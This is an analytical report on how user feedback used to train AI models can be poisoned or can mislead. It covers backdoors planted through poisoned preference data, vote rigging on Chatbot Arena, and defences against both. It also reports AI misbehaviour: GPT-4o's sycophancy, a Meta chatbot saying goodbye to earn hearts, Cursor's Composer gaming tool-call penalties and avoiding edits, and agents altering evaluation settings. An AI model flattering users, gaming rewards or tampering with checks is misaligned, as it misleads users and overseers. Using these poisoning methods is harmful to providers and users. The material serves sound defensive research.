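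In another experiment, a model was trained on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions that came with the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were of this kind and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks, the figure was 15.7%.

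The effect depends on a trigger and closely matching clean data. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated it, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study in which making a quarter of the data clean nearly removed a hidden trait. Their own evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, and none of it involves ratings. But it does show how an obvious precaution could fail. A provider might train a model on a suspicious batch of records alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the batch with similar clean records.

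### Attackers who choose the labels

Rando and Tramèr (2023) started research on this kind of attack in RLHF with *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They imagined a malicious contractor who doesn't write the answers but adds a secret word to some prompts and, for those prompts, marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present.

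Corrupting the finished chatbot was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 in Rando and Tramèr's dataset. The contractor influences the chatbot only indirectly, through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the dataset fixed, so their experiment can't show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned comparisons or their number. Most early work on preference poisoning has the same problem, because it reported percentages without separately varying the amount of clean data. This includes PoisonBench, a set of tests that found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

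An attacker who breaks into a finished dataset might only be able to swap the winner and loser in existing comparisons. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how to carry out such an attack with as few swaps as possible when a provider uses DPO. Their mathematics applies to log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities.

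The main result is that swapping a label changes the training signal by a fixed amount, whatever probability the model currently assigns to the honest winner being better. Suppose that probability is 90%. The honest label then pushes the model towards that answer with a strength of 0.1, because there is little left to learn, while the swapped label pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.9. At 60%, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6. Because the two pushes are in opposite directions, the swap changes the signal by the sum of their strengths, which is always 1, multiplied by a vector that depends only on the two answers and on β, a setting in DPO (unrelated to the β of the common-cause model).

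An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every swap in advance. Let v_i be the shift from swapping comparison i, and let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at the model the attacker wants, which measures how hard the honest data would pull that model away from the attacker's target. The attacker has to choose the fewest swaps that cancel this pull:

minimise Σ x_i subject to Σ x_i v_i = −g, with each x_i equal to 0 or 1

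This is like picking a few arrows from a large pile so that, laid end to end, they reach a given point. The features are scaled so that no single shift is longer than 2β, so the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) swaps, where |g|, the length of g, is the strength of the honest data's pull. For example, if β is 0.1 and |g| is 40, the attacker needs at least 200 swaps.

Deciding whether any set of swaps will work is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker needs only a good solution to one case. Yang and colleagues give two methods. The first repeatedly picks the swap that best closes the remaining gap, and is guaranteed to succeed if the available shifts point in sufficiently different directions. The second turns the problem into a search for the nearest point on a high-dimensional grid. Defenders can also use the analysis, which sometimes proves that no attack with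 a given number of swaps can succeed.

Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that an attacker who adds new comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset, which seems to contradict the constant-number finding. The two results probably apply to attackers with different goals. If the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour in general, all the honest data may counteract the change. If the attacker only wants to change what the model says about burst pipes, honest comparisons about recipes add little or nothing to g, so collecting more of them doesn't make the attack harder, though collecting more about burst pipes would.

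The calculation requires the attacker to see the dataset, know the features and be able to alter any label. Training a large language model also changes the features, so the effect of a swap is not fixed.

### Attackers with an ordinary account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model writes every answer. Users can therefore only approve of things the model already says, which seems harmless at first.

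The attack works because a model's answers vary. The attacker finds prompts to which the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes the false one the attacker wants, then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to approve, and if it always did, approval could hardly make that answer more likely. When there are only two possible answers and the false one has probability p, the expected effect of approving it is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

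Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single clicks. Its training loss, which the provider tries to make as small as possible, is the average over all rated answers of

1 − σ(f·β·(r − z₀)), where r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref is the same probability for the frozen copy, and the baseline z₀ measures how far the model has moved from that copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to changes in the model.

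At the start the two models are identical, so r and z₀ are both 0 and the loss for every rated answer is 0.5. Once training has raised z₀ to 0.1, with β = 1, doubling the probability of an approved answer reduces its loss to about 0.36, and halving the probability of a rejected answer reduces its loss to about 0.31. The loss does not depend on whether an answer is true, or on whether the prompt was a natural question or a strange one designed to get a certain answer.

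The attack also depends on the model generalising from the attacker's strange prompts to ordinary questions, because nobody else will type those prompts. Hillel and colleagues found that the model generalised better when the attacker put the ordinary question inside the strange prompt.

The experiments used a simulated feedback log of 2,000 records, of which the attacker supplied 200, and trained Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. A Qwen model of the same size was used to cross-check the results. The table gives results for this log unless otherwise noted.

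| The attacker's aim | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | Up from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Rare; 16% with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000 |
| False financial news | Up from 34% to 81% | Only with large amounts of poison |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results for the animal are less alarming than they look, because each question had two options and a model guessing at random would choose the false claim half the time. A rate of 51% means that the model no longer reliably rejected the claim that the animal existed, but had not really learned to favour it. When Hillel and colleagues asked what the animal was without offering options, the model usually gave its original answer, even when the attacker had supplied up to 40% of as many as 5,000 records.

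The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in open-ended work. The model wrote programs that skipped the check that they were connected to the genuine website, which could let a criminal intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked better because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and only had to use it more often, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned. If so, the claims-management firm would find it easier to make the insurer's chatbot recommend claims managers, which some models probably do already, than to make it treat an imaginary policy clause as real.

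For comparison, Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who could write the records directly. By writing 10% of a 2,000-record dataset, this attacker got the false claim into 97% of multiple-choice answers and 93% of open-ended ones. Restricting users to rating the model's own answers is therefore a substantial but incomplete defence.

A larger pool of honest feedback gave less protection. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this, much as they do the constant-number finding, to the false ratings all pushing one way while the honest ones push in unrelated directions. One person spending a minute on each rating could supply 100 in less than two hours. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a standard benchmark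 would probably not reveal the attack.

DPO was harder to poison. With the same data on the invented animal, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited success against DPO. Even when the attacker wrote 10% of the comparisons, the attack worked only 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. This may be because DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the poisoned one likely enough to appear.

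Other experiments suggest that this is not reliable protection. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study that planted harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning only 0.5% of the data. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack that poisoned 8% of the comparisons for a small vision-language model remained effective through five passes of DPO training.

Nobody in these experiments attacked a commercial feedback system. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompting method on GPT-5, which gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, but they only checked that its answers varied and did not train it. A provider's filters might remove most of the false ratings, and mixing ratings with other kinds of training might weaken the effect of the rest. The experiments show that a few hundred clicks can change a small model if they reach its training data, but not how many would reach the training data at a large company.

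### Training methods that limit the damage

One defence is to assume that some labels are false and train the model so that those labels have less effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base such a defence on their own attack theory in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The length of the shift v_i depends on the two answers, not on which one is labelled the winner, so a defender can calculate it from data that may already be corrupt. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the largest potential effect before training. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

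They tested it on 160,000 comparisons, 48,000 (30%) of which an attacker had swapped. They measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on honest labels, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker swapped the comparisons with the largest effects, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Trim-K helped much less when the attacker chose swaps to steer the model towards a particular target. Its best version reached 0.118, which is 9.3% lower than the 0.130 for ordinary DPO with the same added penalty for moving away from the starting point.

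An adaptive attacker can avoid the deleted comparisons and swap others. In an extreme case where every comparison has the same potential effect, Trim-K would make matters worse, because deleting 48,000 honest comparisons would raise the attacker's 48,000 swaps from 30% of the original 160,000 comparisons to 43% of the remaining 112,000. The method helps when a minority of comparisons are much more influential than the rest.

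The defender also must know the largest number of labels the attacker could have swapped. If the estimate is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the defender throws away useful honest data, and for smaller attacks this loss can outweigh the defence's benefit. The guarantee covers only log-linear models, although Yang and colleagues have run preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

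### Limits on each user's influence

A provider can also limit how much feedback it uses from each account. If the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, the number of accounts an attacker needs depends on this limit and hardly at all on how many honest users the provider has. Suppose an attack needs 200 ratings. If the provider uses at most five ratings from each account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. Reducing the limit to one raises this to 200, but also discards most of the feedback from the provider's keenest honest users.

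Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer with over 95% accuracy, then vote for a favourite every time it appeared. In a simulation, moving one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 prompts, because the model usually wasn't one of the two on offer. The website's developers knew of no real attempts, but they added or planned defences such as logins, limits on voting rates, and tests to distinguish people from bots, which make an attack harder but not impossible.

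Filtering suspicious votes has similar limits. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that detecting unusual voters works well against some crude strategies, but attackers can make detection less effective by spreading votes across several accounts. Discarding votes that contradict the models' known win rates reduced the rigging, but the best strategies still raised a model by more than six places.

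Another way to limit each person's influence is to take the median of people's preferences instead of the average. Suppose five people's feedback implies scores of −2, −1, −1, 0 and 1 for answers that recommend claims managers. If the fifth person reports 1,000 instead of 1, the average rises from −0.6 to 199.2, but the median stays at −1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that nobody can gain by misreporting under a rule based on this idea, provided the system has direct access to each person's reported preferences. In practice, a provider would have to estimate those preferences from a few clicks.

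*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) reaches a less favourable conclusion about the median. In its model, people want the system to adopt their own report, and they can improve their chances by guessing where the median will fall and reporting that. Everyone's feedback then converges on one point, and the system can keep missing the most accurate person's view. The results differ because people in the two models want different things. In either model, an attacker who controls more than half the accounts also controls the median.

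### Fake accounts and unusual updates

A Sybil attack uses many fake identities to outvote honest people. Such attacks are already common in at least one place where people rate AI systems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings of AI agents on public blockchains and flagged more than 90% of them on some networks as coming from fake accounts. On one network, it flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed to come with proof of payment, and the same share of those with no evidence of any transaction. The raters had supplied the proofs themselves, and nobody had checked them. A rating system could instead verify that the rater had paid the agent. Similarly, the insurer could count ratings only from customers with a policy number.

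Checking people's identity only when they sign up may not be enough. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) points out that an attacker who gets many accounts past that check can then keep them running with little effort. It proposes regular short tasks that need a person's attention in real time, so that fake accounts keep taking effort to run. This assumes there are tasks that people can do quickly and AI can't, which is becoming harder to guarantee. The tasks would also annoy honest users, who might stop giving feedback.

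In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) compared identity checks with methods that discard unusual contributions. They simulated ten hospitals that jointly trained a model to predict which patients would die. Each hospital trained a copy on its own records and shared only the resulting weights. An attacker added fake hospitals that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the model's accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and values below 0.5 mean the model tended to rank patients the wrong way round.

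| Defence | 5 fakes | 10 fakes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: average all contributions | 0.74 | 0.25 | Fakes of any kind, if there are enough |
| Take the median of each weight | 0.88 | 0.19 | Fakes that make up half the participants |
| Krum: keep the contribution closest to its neighbours | 0.89 | 0.11 | Fakes that make up half the participants |
| Shrink unusually large contributions | 0.74 | 0.20 | Fakes of normal size |
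| FoolsGold: discount contributions that look too alike | 0.89 | 0.89 | Fakes that differ from one another |
| Admit only hospitals with a verified credential | 0.87 | 0.87 | Genuine members who turn hostile |

FoolsGold seems to be the best of the methods that look only at the content of contributions, but it failed badly when the attacker adapted. Tertulino and colleagues had five fake participants send random contributions that differed from one another. The honest hospitals' contributions were similar because they were all learning about the same disease patterns. FoolsGold treats similarity as a sign of an attack, so it gave all the weight to the fakes, and accuracy fell to 0.46.

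The identity check rejected every fake hospital, whatever it sent, but could not stop a real hospital from reversing its own data. When the two largest hospitals did this, accuracy fell to 0.41 on average. Combining the identity check with the median kept accuracy at 0.89, because the check prevented the attacker from adding members and the two hostile hospitals were a minority of the ten. The combination still relies on an honest licensing body and a majority of honest members.

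A chatbot provider would find this hard to copy. Hospitals are already licensed, whereas a consumer chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom would not want to prove who they are before asking about their health. A provider could train only on feedback from verified business customers, but it would then learn mostly what businesses want.

Attackers who are a small minority of all users may still be the majority on a particular subject. In the hospital experiment, every participant contributed to the same prediction task, so honest members could outvote hostile ones, but users of a chatbot rate answers on different subjects. The attacker in the financial news test supplied only 1% of the records, far below the half needed to defeat a median. On an obscure subject, however, such as an animal that doesn't exist, the attacker may be the only person who gives any ratings. A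 median would protect the answers that many people rate, but an attacker can choose a subject that hardly anyone else asks about.

Users could also judge each update for themselves. In *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) designed a method called RankGuard for a search engine with no central server, in which people's computers exchange improvements to a shared ranking model. Each computer tests an incoming model against its owner's past clicks, and gives it more weight the better it fits those clicks compared with the current model. Without a defence, an attack by 20 of 100 computers reduced ranking quality from 0.42 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. RankGuard did better than the other defences in most tests, including some with attacks designed specifically to get past it.

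These attackers wanted to make everyone's results worse, which a test on past clicks is well suited to detect. The test might miss a backdoor on a subject the user has never searched for. Gregoriadis and colleagues also leave the problem of fake identities to other defences. The insurer could test every new version of its model in a similar way, using a private set of questions about its own policies with answers its staff have checked. But unlike RankGuard's users, the insurer can refuse a bad update only if its provider keeps the old version running.

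## What has gone wrong in feedback loops already in use

The experiments on feedback poisoning used small models and simulated logs, but attackers have tried the same thing on at least one large commercial system. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from people who click "report spam" or "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported that spammers had made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead the filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Many other people receive the same message and can report it, which gives a spam filter some protection. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, so nobody else can contradict the rating.

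The best-documented failure of a chatbot's feedback loop did not involve an attacker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

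OpenAI builds a model update from many small changes, which it tests separately and then combines. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

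Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. The new ratings shift the scores 0.12 points towards the flattering answer, and another change shifts them a further 0.1. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 points higher and training makes flattery more common.

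OpenAI had four kinds of checks before release, and none of them stopped the update.

| Check | What it covered | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
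| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

An A/B test gives some people the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. This one involved real users, but one of its main measures was the thumbs-up rate, which the update had trained the model to raise. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or merely more flattering. The insurer would have the same problem if it trained its chatbot on customers' ratings and then used those ratings to check it. It would learn more by checking how often customers who were told they were covered had their claims paid.

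OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they did not explicitly look for it in their hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good numbers, but a few experts had doubts about it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because a sudden switch might have caused other problems. Some users therefore had the sycophantic model for about five days.

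OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong, but it will only help if managers are willing to delay a popular update because a few colleagues are uneasy about it.

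Honest users supplied the ratings that favoured flattery, but OpenAI decided how much those ratings counted. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A test at Meta suggests this change may be harder to make than it sounds.

### Meta's test with heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more of the heart reactions that users can add to an answer. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so they first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one. They then trained the chatbot with this reward and separate rewards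 for helpfulness and safety, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it did so turn after turn.

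But the goodbyes can't explain most of the increase in hearts. If they still got twice the average number, the extra goodbyes would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a more positive tone, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company. But both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the insurer's chatbot needs to ask questions, such as how long a customer's house was empty when a pipe burst.

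The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. Safety scores fell slightly for both new versions, even though the training included a separate safety reward. This failure happened because honest users' reactions created the wrong incentive and the model learned to exploit it.

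Before training, hearts were linked to users returning, but this did not guarantee that more hearts would mean a better chatbot. A measure of long-term satisfaction could fail in the same way, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may be satisfied for months.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, the programming tool that lost access to some outside models in September 2026, also trains its own. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the system handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many acceptances and rejections to learn from.

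A simplified version of Tab's reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly the same number of suggestions but saw fewer that they didn't want.

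In 2026 Cursor applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming jobs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version for serious declines in quality and releases it if the results are good. Because the cycle is short, the model learns from reactions to its own recent answers. Reactions to an older version would be less informative, and training on them could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

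In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can update its model several times a day could accumulate many of them.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer makes to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so making one on a task that Composer was likely to fail avoided the penalty for failure. Training made invalid calls more common, and Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

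In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking first is often sensible, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and Composer began to edit less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the job. Tab can also score zero by doing nothing, but this is intentional, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. Composer's users, by contrast, have asked for work. Likewise, an insurer that penalised its chatbot for wrong answers but not for referring people to staff might end up with a chatbot that referred everyone. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) guard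 against this in a test environment for AI agents by giving the lowest possible score to an agent that fails to deliver a valid file.

Here the model caused the problem, through flaws in the reward that Cursor wrote. Graders also need protection, because OpenAI agents changed the settings of an evaluation in July 2026.

### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because every step from data collection to scoring may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will react badly to cheating, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

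*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar argument about a video recommender. The system's earlier version learned from a reward model, which was open to reward hacking. In live tests, training on users' actual behaviour increased watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for the reward model. But these figures measure how much people watched, so they can't show whether the recommendations were good for them.

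Many users will reward cheating that pleases them, even though they can be expected to expose cheating that gets in their way. The GPT-4o update is a strong example, because real users tried the sycophantic version before its release and their reactions encouraged OpenAI to go ahead. Meta's users gave the most hearts to the version that said goodbye too often. Cursor's own evidence that users expose cheating is mixed, since the company says it discovered through monitoring, not complaints, that Composer was avoiding edits.

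The argument works best when users can quickly see whether an answer was right. A programmer can run the code and soon find out if it crashes. The insurer's customer may give the chatbot a thumbs-up and learn only months later, when a claim fails, that the policy excludes empty houses. Programmers can miss problems too, because code that skips a security check, like the code that Hillel and colleagues trained a model to write, can run well and stay in the product. A reward for lasting edits would then reinforce it.

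A short cycle also makes gradual changes harder to notice. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise a fault in one new version, and Cursor could release nine versions in that time. Suppose each version is 1% worse than the last at admitting uncertainty, and the release test allows declines of up to 2%. Every version would pass if Cursor compared it only with the one before, but the ninth would be almost 9% worse than the original. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would reveal the decline.

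### What users' reactions say about an answer

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In one pattern, the model confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In another, it wrote complete messages to a romantic partner, which the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

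They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its judgements, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Users therefore gave the model low ratings for harm they had noticed, but not for false beliefs they still held.

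A provider that used these ratings directly would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most. The ratings don't prove that users prefer harmful answers, because they covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Anthropic's researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best. It picked disempowering answers about as often as random selection would have. It seemed less biased than the raw ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

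A user's next message may be more informative than a click. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations and found that feedback was very common late in long ones. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users congratulated models for answering requests that should have been refused. Some did this to encourage the model to go further. These users were closer to attackers than to honest raters, although they were trying to influence one conversation and probably not the model's training.

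Liu and colleagues used the negative messages to produce better answers, then trained a model on those answers. The model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Even identifying the feedback was difficult. When they asked a model to sort every user message into praise, complaint or neither, it agreed with human readers only 55% of the time.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such feedback is more useful than it appears. They asked two models to improve the answers in 1,000 real conversations where users had complained, with and without showing them the complaint.

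| Model | Fixed the problem without the complaint | Fixed it with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which of the two answers was better. The judge chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. This is another form of the shared errors that Kim and Goel measured, because a judge that can't detect what was wrong with an answer also can't detect the correction. Similarly, in the earlier study, a reward model preferred answers that used the complaint over answers written from scratch 19% of the time without seeing the complaint, and 48% after seeing it.

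AI judges may therefore have hidden some of the benefit in earlier research. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model correct one answer, not whether training on thousands of complaints improves it in general. A model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. On artificial examples with known errors, where agreement was strong, complaints still helped both models. The researchers also found that fewer than half of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it must be vegan has not found a fault in the original answer.

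### When learning from users makes a model worse

These studies covered feedback from a single period, but errors can build up if a model learns from its users every day. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated daily learning with two very small models. Each did 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. In some runs the judge was a separate model that saw only the request and the user's reaction.

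One version of this judge classified polite disappointment as approval, such as when a customer thanked the model for trying and said they would look elsewhere. Three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models that learned from it stayed close to those trained on the true results for two weeks. By day 60, they had too few lessons, though almost all were still correct, and had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

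A separate experiment is closer to the insurer's situation. Customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the model had done what it promised. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Across 97 two-week runs in a simulated shop, models did worse the more failures their lessons contained (correlation −0.81).

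These models were hundreds of times smaller than a commercial chatbot, and real users may be less polite than simulated ones. But even a model that interprets reactions better can't recover information that the user never had. The insurer could supply that information by labelling the chatbot's original answer as right or wrong after settling the claim. This would be slow and would cover only the people who made a claim.

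Tan and colleagues also point out that a user who judges one result may reveal that it was poor without revealing what a better one would look like. In their method, the agent makes more attempts in private copies of the task and scores them itself, using the user's one reaction as a guide. This improved performance in their tests, but it again relies partly on the model's own judgement.

### Manipulation of public leaderboards

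People's preferences also determine which models look best to buyers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns its visitors' votes between pairs of models into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores. Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes together, so a vote can affect a model that wasn't in the match. If B loses to C, B's score falls, and A may overtake it.

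*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. Any one model appears in only about 1% of matches, so an attacker who waits for it wastes most of their effort. The simulated attacker instead voted strategically in every match, including those between other models, and raised one model by 15 places with about 27,000 new votes. Smaller rises needed only hundreds of votes.

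*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested this and two other methods on 55 models and just over 100,000 real votes from Arena, allowing up to 10,000 extra votes or ten extra models.

| Method | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Identifies the models and votes in whatever way helps the favourite | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions of a kind that the favourite answers unusually well | 15 places |
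| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of another model that loses to the favourite but beats its rivals | 15 places |
| Prompting and nomination together | Does both | 45 places |

These are the largest effects, and most models moved much less. Some of the methods are simple. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the extra questions were all in Hungarian. Every vote in such a campaign can be honest, because the model does give the better answer in Hungarian. Logins and bot detection might not stop it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. They also tried to counter added copies with a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest rise from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average rise.

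The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes in this test, so it might take up to 100,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over five million. Adding honest data protects better here than in the poisoning experiments, because all the honest votes about a model count towards the same score and directly counteract the false ones.

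All three methods are known only from simulations. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try them on a live leaderboard. The documented disputes are about the companies being ranked and the operator's rules.

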